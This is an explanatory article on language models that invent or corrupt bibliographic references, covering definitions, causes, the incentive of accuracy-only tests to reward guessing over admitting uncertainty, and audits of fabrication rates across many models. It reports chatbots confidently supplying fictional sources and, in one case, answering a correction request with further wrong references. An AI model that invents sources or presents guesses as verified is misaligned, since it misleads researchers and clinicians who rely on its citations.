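# Fabricated references from language models in academic and clinical writing

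## What is a fabricated reference?

A fabricated reference is a bibliography entry for a publication that does not exist. It looks like any other entry, with authors, a title, a journal, a year and page numbers. A few appeared in journals before computers could write prose, but they have become much easier to produce since late 2022, when chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT became widely available. A chatbot can write a convincing one in seconds, even for a user who wanted a real source.

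Such a chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It builds an answer by repeating that prediction. A model working alone writes a reference the same way it writes any other sentence, without looking anything up. In a system with retrieval, other software searches the web or a database and passes the results to the model, which can then copy a title from a record but still writes the final entry itself.

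### What an author asserts by citing

An author who cites a source claims that the source exists where a reader can find it and that it supports the sentence citing it. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), starts from the same two claims. Either can be false on its own, since a real article may not support the sentence, and the cited article may not exist even when the sentence is true.

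Authors add an identifier, a code that points to one publication, to help readers find a source. Medical papers mostly use two kinds. One is the DOI (digital object identifier), which consists of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash. Publishers get DOIs through registration agencies, and the non-profit DOI Foundation governs the system. When a reader enters a DOI in a browser, the system looks it up and redirects the reader to the publication. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* calls this resolving the DOI. If the article moves to a new web page, the publisher updates the record and the DOI stays the same.

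The other is the PMID, or PubMed identifier. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) gives one to each article in PubMed, its index of biomedical literature, as Texas Wesleyan University's *DOI & PMID* explains. PMIDs do not change, and the NLM never reuses one, according to *What is PMID?*, a guide from the library of California State University, Long Beach. PubMed used to display a second number beside the PMID, but users found the pair confusing, and the NLM announced in *Future of the MEDLINE Unique Identifier* (2001) that it would keep only the PMID.

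A working identifier, such as a DOI, may lead to a different article from the one named in the reference, so the reader has to compare the two.

### One invented reference and four kinds of failure

Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, give an example where that comparison matters. Both specialize in fertility preservation, which means protecting a patient's chance of having children before a treatment, such as chemotherapy, that can destroy it. They had ChatGPT-4 write a review of the subject for men and for boys before puberty, one section at a time. After each section, they asked for references with prompts such as "Give me 5 references for the last paragraph." ChatGPT-4 therefore supplied the references after it had written the text, which was not based on them.

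For the introduction, ChatGPT-4 cited an article whose title began "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys". The reference listed G. Shetty, M. L. Meistrich and L. I. Lipshultz, all real researchers in the field, as the authors, and placed the article in volume 55 of *Pediatric Blood & Cancer*, pages 399 to 401. It also gave a DOI, 10.1002/pbc.22492, which includes the journal's initials. Safrai and Orwig found that no article with this title exists. The DOI leads to a different article by other authors. That article is also about fertility preservation, so a hurried reader who follows the link may well check no further.

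A *fabricated reference* is one whose stated title matches no existing publication, even if its authors are real or its DOI works. Topaz and colleagues apply the same test, calling a reference fabricated only if they can't find its title in PubMed, two other large databases of scholarly works, or Google Scholar.

A *corrupted reference* describes a real work but gets details wrong. ChatGPT-4 produced one for the section on ethics and law when it cited a good practice guide on cross-border reproductive care from ESHRE, the European fertility society. The title, the journal and the first two authors were right. The other four people listed did not write the guide, though they have written on related subjects, some of them in other ESHRE guidelines.

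A *misattributed reference* has a valid identifier that leads to a different article. The hormone reference has this fault too, but it counts as fabricated because its title is invented and the title test comes first. More often, the cited work is real and only the identifier is wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in survey papers about AI, lists 41 real works with faulty identifiers. For 30 of them the identifier leads to another work, and for another five the DOI does not resolve.

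An *unsupported citation* points to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose an author noticed that the hormone title was invented, looked up the article that the DOI leads to, and cited that article instead, for a statement about hormone treatment that it does not contain. The title, names and numbers in the entry would all be correct, so someone would have to read the article to find the fault.

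ChatGPT-4 gave Safrai and Orwig 25 references. Nine were correct in every detail, twelve had a real title with something else wrong, and four were fabricated. The twelve corrupted references worried them more than the fabricated ones, because they thought a reasonably competent researcher would probably catch the fabrications, whereas even an expert might accept a corrupted entry on seeing familiar names beside a relevant title.

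Researchers define fabricated references differently, which matters when comparing published rates. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that verifies references, labels any entry with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. This would include a reference with a real title, a wrong year and another paper's DOI. Topaz and colleagues would classify the same entry as a "reference error" and not count it as a fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, also uses a strict definition. The entry must contain provably false information, not just omit an author or venue, and repeated searches by hand must fail to find a matching publication.

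Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, classify errors in individual fields of a reference, such as the DOI or page range. They call a value "fabricated" if it has no traceable source and "substituted" if it belongs to another real paper. They make this distinction because a substituted value suggests that the model retrieved the wrong record, while a fabricated one suggests that the model made it up.

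A wrong detail doesn't prove that a language model produced the reference. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* describes a reference that credits a 2023 feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A." Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden wrote the feature and Pawel Jońca illustrated it, so the error probably came from software that picked up the illustrator's credit instead of the writers'.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

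People usually call plausible but false output from a language model a *hallucination*, and fabricated references are one kind. Some researchers dislike the word. The best-known complaint is *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications* (Emsley, 2023), an editorial in *Schizophrenia*, the journal Emsley edits.

Emsley was planning a study of brain changes during antipsychotic treatment and asked ChatGPT which regions to examine. It suggested the thalamus, which surprised him, so he asked for supporting references and got five. One was an unsupported citation, a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus. He could not trace three of the other four, and the DOIs led to unrelated publications. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the bad references, it apologised and gave a "correct" one that was also wrong, and then another.

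Emsley argues that "hallucination" is the wrong word for made-up references because a hallucination is a false perception. He prefers two terms from the US Office of Research Integrity, which defines *fabrication* as making up data or results and *falsification* as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. These terms fit imperfectly because their definitions concern data and results, not bibliographies, and because they describe misconduct, which suggests that someone is to blame. Emsley acknowledges the difficulty and allows that "confabulation" would be the better word if one assumes no malicious intent.

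Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) also argue for "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, saying that a more exact metaphor helps researchers and the public understand how these systems fail. The term has since also acquired a narrower meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the same question can get a different answer on another run. Under this definition, a model that repeats the same falsehood every time because its training text contained it is not confabulating.

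*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* finds that there is still no universally accepted definition of hallucination. But a reference can be called fabricated without assuming anything about the model's mind, because a search can show whether the title exists. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "fabricated" for the creation of sources that do not exist and states that the word does not imply an intent to deceive.

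### Reference errors before language models

Medical authors were careless with references long before language models began generating them. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". Researchers who later measured the problem distinguished *citation errors*, which are wrong details such as a misspelled name, from *quotation errors*, where the source does not say what the author claims. Citation errors correspond roughly to corrupted references, and serious quotation errors to unsupported citations.

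A common summary is that about one reference in four in medical journals contains an error. Topaz and colleagues repeat this figure in a passage that appears in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). It very probably comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), which pooled 28 studies and found a quotation error rate of 25.4%. Many of those errors were small. Wrong bibliographic details are a different kind of error and seem even more common. Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, which covers 66 surveys of reference accuracy, gives a median citation error rate of 38%.

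The estimated rate of quotation errors has since fallen. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found 16.9% wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. They give examples from one of the earliest surveys. A minor error turned 42 abscesses in 40 patients into "42 patients". In a major error, authors made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome.

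The lower rate reflects a new counting method, not more careful authors. Baethge and Jergas now allow for papers that quote the same reference several times, and with this method the original 28 studies yield 17.0%. They found no trend in either direction since the 1980s.

These numbers cover almost no invented sources, because Jergas and Baethge excluded from the 2015 calculation any reference so defective that nobody could find the source. The older surveys therefore offer no baseline for fabricated references in the strict sense. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are a plausible early source of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues name them as one origin, along with deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI. But their audit begins with papers from January 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, so it cannot show how much mills padded bibliographies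 before then.

"The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two coauthors, is a well-documented imaginary source from the earlier period. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced it in *The mystery of the phantom reference* and found that the publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. By October 2017 the citation database Web of Science listed 398 citations to it, nearly 90% of them in conference proceedings. Harzing's explanation is that most of the citing authors had filled in a template and forgotten to delete the sample entry. This does not explain every case. Of the 20 most-cited papers that cited the phantom, Harzing could open 12, and eight of those used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject.

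### What changes when the source does not exist

The Van der Geer entry was a single string of text, so anyone who had heard of it could search for it. A language model can write a new entry for each request and fit it to the subject. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, which they describe as specific to the topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers.

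A fabricated reference also leaves the reader worse off than an ordinary error does, because there is no study to check the claim against. A reader who doubts a misquoted study can open it, see what the researchers measured and correct the claim. With a fabricated reference, there are no methods to criticise or data to reanalyse, and the people named as authors cannot answer questions about work they never did. The claim itself may still be true, even though the evidence cited for it is, as Topaz and colleagues put it, "fictional". Safrai and Orwig judged 23 of the 27 checkable statements in ChatGPT-4's review to be correct, but only nine of its 25 references.

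How much a fabricated reference matters in medicine depends partly on the kind of document it appears in, because most clinicians rely on summaries of the research rather than reading every study on a condition. In a *narrative review*, experts summarise a field and choose their sources by their own judgement. ChatGPT-4's fertility article imitated this form. In a *systematic review*, researchers set their question and search rules in advance and then look for every study that fits. For their systematic review, Baethge and Jergas registered a plan, screened 5,094 database records, read 52 reports in full and had two people extract the data independently.

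A *clinical guideline* is a formal set of recommendations for care that a professional or public body draws from reviewed evidence. Guidelines are often based on reviews, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. A *treatment pathway* turns such recommendations into the steps a particular hospital or health service follows for a condition. For a boy about to start chemotherapy, the pathway might specify who raises fertility with his parents, when they do so, and which clinic the cancer team refers the family to.

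## Why do language models invent references?

The DOI that ChatGPT-4 gave Safrai and Orwig for the invented hormone article had the initials of *Pediatric Blood & Cancer* in the right place. The model's training text presumably contained so many DOIs that it could write one for any journal, even without a matching article. A model learns the form of a reference far more easily than the details of any particular one, and most explanations of fabricated references start from this difference.

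### Writing a reference one piece at a time

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reference is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example that shows roughly where a model's factual knowledge ends. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. It dated the paper to 2010 and placed it in a real marketing journal,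 volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

The prompt had specified the order of the fields, so a surname was almost certain to come first, but which surname was less certain. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who have published together, so the first surname made the second more likely, but GPT-4.1 gave both of them the wrong initials. The title matches a real one by three other researchers, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", as far as the word "Using". A model that had memorised the real title would have given "iso-value" a high probability next. GPT-4.1 continued with "Customer Data", a more ordinary phrase, and the rest of the title follows naturally from it. Almost any small number would have been plausible for the page numbers.

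The training text contains millions of examples of how a reference is laid out, from authors to page numbers, but perhaps only a handful of copies of the reference for any one little-known article. The model computes a probability for an unfamiliar page number just as it does for the comma beside it, so the finished entry doesn't show which details are less certain.

Small chances of error also add up. Suppose a reference entry has 20 tokens that the model cannot work out from the format, and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Most such entries would therefore contain an error, even though nearly all of their tokens were correct.

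In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the errors to what a model can and cannot learn from its training text. They argue that writing one word at a time does not itself cause the errors, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### How much repetition a record needs

Niimi tried to measure how often a paper has to appear in the training text before a model can reproduce its bibliographic record. He asked GPT-4.1, without search, to name five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then looked for all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen records were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

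OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears there. Highly cited papers appear in more reference lists, blogs and teaching materials. For the real papers, Niimi used software to score how closely each generated record matched the true one, with 1 as a near-perfect match. The scale is lenient. One record scored 0.798 even though its coauthors, journal, volume and pages were invented.

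The relation was log-linear, which means that similarity rose in step with the logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line for 81 real papers was:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

This predicts a similarity of about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the predicted similarity. Citation count accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity, and the predictions were much more reliable for famous papers than for obscure ones.

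Niimi also reports two citation thresholds. The lower, near 90, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the same data, and Niimi interprets it as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing records to recalling them. The upper, near 1,200, has a weaker basis because it comes from a single paper with 1,248 citations, the least-cited in a cluster of near-perfect records. Niimi writes that GPT-4.1 reproduces records above this level almost word for word, but the study's error cases include four papers with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations. One of them, which introduced retrieval-augmented generation, has more than 12,000 citations, yet GPT-4.1 got its year, venue, volume and pages wrong.

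Language models recall some parts of a record more easily than others. Among the 68 partly wrong records, accuracy for titles and first authors rose steadily with citation count from fairly low levels. Coauthors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for well-known papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in many kinds of text, while volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. ChatGPT-4's version of the ESHRE guide fits this pattern fairly well. It gave the right title and first two authors, then listed four people who did not write the guide.

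Fame can cause a different error, which Niimi calls memory interference. Ian Goodfellow and his coauthors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", credited it to Goodfellow's group and named the journal that published the 2020 article. Niimi counted this as a real paper with errors, but it would count as fabricated under a strict title test.

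Niimi compares the effect to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which a partial cue retrieves the closest stored pattern. When two stored patterns are very similar, they can merge, and the cue then retrieves a blend of both. Niimi presents this as an analogy and did not examine the inside of GPT-4.1.

The thresholds are less certain than the general link between repetition and recall because they come from one model and 100 records in one discipline. Citation habits differ between fields, so a model may recall a medical paper with 90 citations much better or worse than a computer science paper with the same number.

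### Do models learn publication years?

Niimi's result for publication years is unusual. There was almost no correlation between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 gave the right year (r = 0.038), and Niimi concludes that years "remain essentially unlearned". In Niimi's account, the model guesses a year from the period when research on the topic was most active.

A larger biomedical test seems to contradict this. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without search to supply the reference missing from a passage. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the year was right 95.8% of the time. When the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, the year was right 65.0% of the time. The combined rate was about 87%.

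Part of the conflict disappears when we compare what each study measured. A correlation near zero means that GPT-4.1 did no better on the years of famous papers than on those of obscure ones, but it could still have gotten many of them right. Niimi also calculated the correlation only for the 68 partly wrong records, leaving out the 15 perfect ones, which all had the right year and included some of the most-cited papers in the sample.

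The prompt may explain much of the rest. Niimi asked for "recent" papers and supplied a template with 2023 as the sample year. Niimi prints four error cases in full, for papers from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023. It may have copied the year from the template. Repeating the experiment with a different sample year would show whether it did.

The template may also have distorted the results for journals. It had fields for a journal, volume and issue, although many important computer science papers appear at conferences. GPT-4.1 attributed the conference paper on retrieval-augmented generation to a journal. In the biomedical test, the journal was correct in 97.1% of the references with a working identifier.

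The two studies had similar findings about authors. Topaz and colleagues found that even when the identifier worked, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors.

### Why error-free training text would not be enough

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer a more general explanation. They studied *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and show that the resulting *base model* will produce false statements even if every statement in the training text is true.

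The proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. A model that wrote only true statements could also serve as a judge, because it would give true statements a higher probability than false ones. So if the training text does not contain enough information to judge some kind of statement, a model trained on it will also make errors when it writes such statements.

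In the formal version, V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judging test is an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off with how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

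The factor of two comes from how the test works. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but passes only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes each false statement that passes at least twice as often as the test includes it. True statements that fail the test cause errors less directly. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The few true statements among them can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

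The best-known consequence is that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and their introduction gives references to non-existent articles as an example of hallucination.

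The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, the next item is quite likely to be new. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text therefore estimates how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from it. A guess at that person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

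The full bound subtracts three corrections from the one-off share: 2/|E|, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with a billion examples and perfect calibration, the corrections lower the bound from 20% to about 19%. With a million examples, the last term alone subtracts about 12 percentage points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

This result explains false birthdays better than it explains fabricated references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. Authors want people to find their work, so a publication usually appears in several places, such as a CV, a web page and other papers' reference lists. References should therefore include few one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references.

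They suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores such information, since the network is less reliable than a database built from the same text. Their simplest example of a poor model is an old type of program that looked only at the previous two words. Even with more training text, it could not have told whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the deciding word came earlier in the sentence.

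Niimi's results support this explanation. A paper with 90 citations almost certainly appeared more than once in the training text, but GPT-4.1 was only beginning to recall such papers reliably. The one-off argument may still apply to individual details, such as the page numbers of a rarely cited article.

The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues write that it is inevitable "only for base models", and they describe a system that would never hallucinate because it would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a system must be badly calibrated, meaning that it would not reproduce the mix of statements in its training text. Poor calibration of this kind is acceptable in a product, because developers train a base model further before releasing it. A finished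 chatbot can therefore abstain when it cannot supply a reliable reference.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think chatbots say "I don't know" too rarely because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

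Suppose a test asks for the paper that first reported a certain drug interaction, and a model has a candidate with a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better.

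A guess with a chance p of being right and a penalty L for being wrong has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). Abstaining always scores zero, so guessing is better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score of a guess at four levels of confidence, using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
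|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

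For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from different companies. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost one point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that prevented many false answers. Stating the penalty in the question, without the safeguard, raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model abstained more sensibly when given the scoring rule.

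All this shows which behaviour the tests favour, but not how much of the fabrication in today's chatbots comes from them, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The user's request can also discourage a model from abstaining. Safrai and Orwig asked ChatGPT-4 for five references at a time. Niimi let GPT-4.1 leave uncertain fields blank, but also required five papers and forbade any explanation, and admits that this left the model no real way to answer "I don't know".

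A language model can decline to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, declined about half of their requests.

### Signs that a model lacks the record

A model can withhold invented references while still giving the ones it has learned only if some signal distinguishes the two. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for such a signal in the models of the time in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. They borrowed an idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions because people inventing a story tend to disagree about details.

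Six models each suggested five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as invented if a web search for it in quotation marks found nothing. On a sample of 100, four computer scientists agreed with this method at least 99% of the time. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other five models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

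Next they asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who wrote each paper. In their illustration, for the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model names three computer scientists in two sessions and two others in the third. The model then rated how far the lists of authors overlapped. Low overlap suggests that the model has no stored record and is composing a new list of likely names each time. For comparison, they also asked the model directly, ten times, whether each paper existed.

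For GPT-4, the test based on authors had an AUC of 0.878. This is the chance that the test ranks a random real title above a random invented one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The best version of the direct question did about as well, at 0.887. The test based on authors worked better than the direct question for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two worked best. The smaller models gave much weaker signals.

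The test fails when a model invents the same details each time. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. The title was so close to the famous *Introduction to Operations Research* that in all three sessions GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real book. The test also mistook real references for invented ones when a model could produce the title but not the authors.

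Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not entirely a problem of training, because a model's own answers can often show that a title is invented. This is compatible with Niimi's finding that models never learn many records properly. Even without a particular record, GPT-4 could respond differently to a title it had seen than to one it had made up, and a better method of generating text could use that difference to decide when to abstain.

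Researchers have more recently looked for the signal inside the model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has developed tools for tracing patterns of activity in a model, which it compares to a microscope. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declines questions about unfamiliar subjects by default, but that internal circuits that respond to known names can override this. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, Claude declined to answer. When they then introduced signals of familiarity into the model, it gave plausible but false details about him. Because the researchers changed the signal themselves, this is evidence that it helps cause the false answers.

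The override can also go wrong without any interference. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, whose name may be familiar enough to stop Claude from declining to answer even when it lacks the information the user wants. Fabricated references could arise in the same way when someone asks for a paper by a prominent specialist. The specialist's name may appear often in the model's training data even if the model has learned little about what that person published. This is a conjecture, because the Batkin experiment tested biographical details, not references.

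## How often do models invent references when asked for them?

Researchers usually test this by asking a model for references, searching for each one and counting those that do not exist. For models without search, the published rates range from 8% to 98%. The rates vary partly because some models invent references much more often than others, and partly because researchers asked for different things and counted differently.

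### The first tests

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports the best-known early test. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4, the paid version, write short literature reviews on 42 subjects, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. The subjects were broad, of the kind American universities set for first-year students, so both models could draw on well-known works.

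Walters and Wilder also list six earlier studies. The five medical ones found fabrication rates between 17% and 69%. In one of these, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 30 short medical papers with a PMID for every reference. It invented 47% of the 115 references, and only 7% were correct in every detail. The fabrication rate varied by topic and was 66% in papers on healthcare disparities but 36% in papers on prevention.

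### Twenty-six models on the same passages

In April and July 2026, Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models on 69 passages from published biomedical papers. They removed one reference from each passage and asked for the complete missing reference, including a PMID or DOI. They counted a reference as real if the paper existed, even if it wasn't the original one or didn't support the passage.

Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated references. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it. The models declined to give a reference in the remaining 1.7%. Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral, invented the largest share of its references, at 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%.

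The passages may have been harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was a fabrication that the team had found in print, and some of those passages may have no real paper that fits. Topaz and colleagues adjusted their results for passage type but kept the same mix of 50 and 19, so the adjusted results don't show how the models would do on ordinary passages.

Model size made a large difference. GPT-4o invented 35.9% of its references, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini invented 83.4%. The rate for OpenAI's main models barely changed for a year and a half, from 35.9% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and 36.4% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It then fell to 14.5% with GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

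The five models released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%. That average is a poor estimate for any one of them, because one weak model, Mistral Small, produced about a quarter of the responses and about half of the fabrications. The other four had a combined rate of about 24%.

A model with a low fabrication rate can still get the details of its references wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented only 13.0% of its references, but just 19.9% of its responses were correct in every field the team checked. The main reason was invented coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this stricter measure, at 54.6%.

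### When a model declines to answer

Suppose two models each get 100 requests for a reference. The first answers all of them and invents 20 references, a fabrication rate of 20%. The second declines 50 requests, answers the other 50 and invents 10 references. Its fabrication rate is 10% per request, half the first model's, but 20% per answer, the same as the first model's.

In the test, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, so its rate rises from 10.2% to 21.3% when we count only the requests it answered. The table shows the same conversion for four other models.

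| Model | Fabricated, share of all responses | Declined | Fabricated, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 drops from first place to fourth. The first column may be more useful for choosing a model, since a refusal doesn't add a false reference to a bibliography. Readers who already have a reference from the model and want to know whether it exists need the last column.

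There is little sign that declining to answer some requests made the remaining references more reliable. Per answer, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly ever declined. This is weak evidence because the two are different models and Topaz and colleagues collected only 382 responses from Claude Opus 4.8.

How often a model declines also depends on the question. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 20 patient questions about the skin condition rosacea, with search off. After each answer, they asked for full citations of the "specific external references used". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined only 2.6% of the time in the 26-model test, gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references every time, and for some questions at least half were fabricated.

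The wording probably explains Claude's behaviour. A model without search has not used any external references, so declining was the accurate answer. The other two chatbots could only have reconstructed their lists afterwards.

### How close a match has to be

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is the largest audit by number of references, with 69,557 collected from ten mid-sized and small models. It reports rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates measure something different from those in the 26-model test, although the numbers look similar.

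Naser's software compared each reference with three databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The headline rate counted any reference scoring below 80 as "hallucinated". On a plain reading of that formula, a reference with the exact title of a real paper, the wrong year and half of the authors right would score 70. Naser's headline rate would therefore include it as a hallucination, while Topaz and colleagues would count it as a real paper.

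This affects most of his cases, since 58.3% of the references below 80 scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another language model search the web for 75 references from that band, and it classified 71 as real. So more than half of the "hallucinated" references were probably corrupted references to real papers. Only 6.0% scored below 30, where the software found no resemblance to any indexed publication. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the ten models' rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

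Five models appear in both studies:

| Model | Topaz and colleagues | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | 22.8% |

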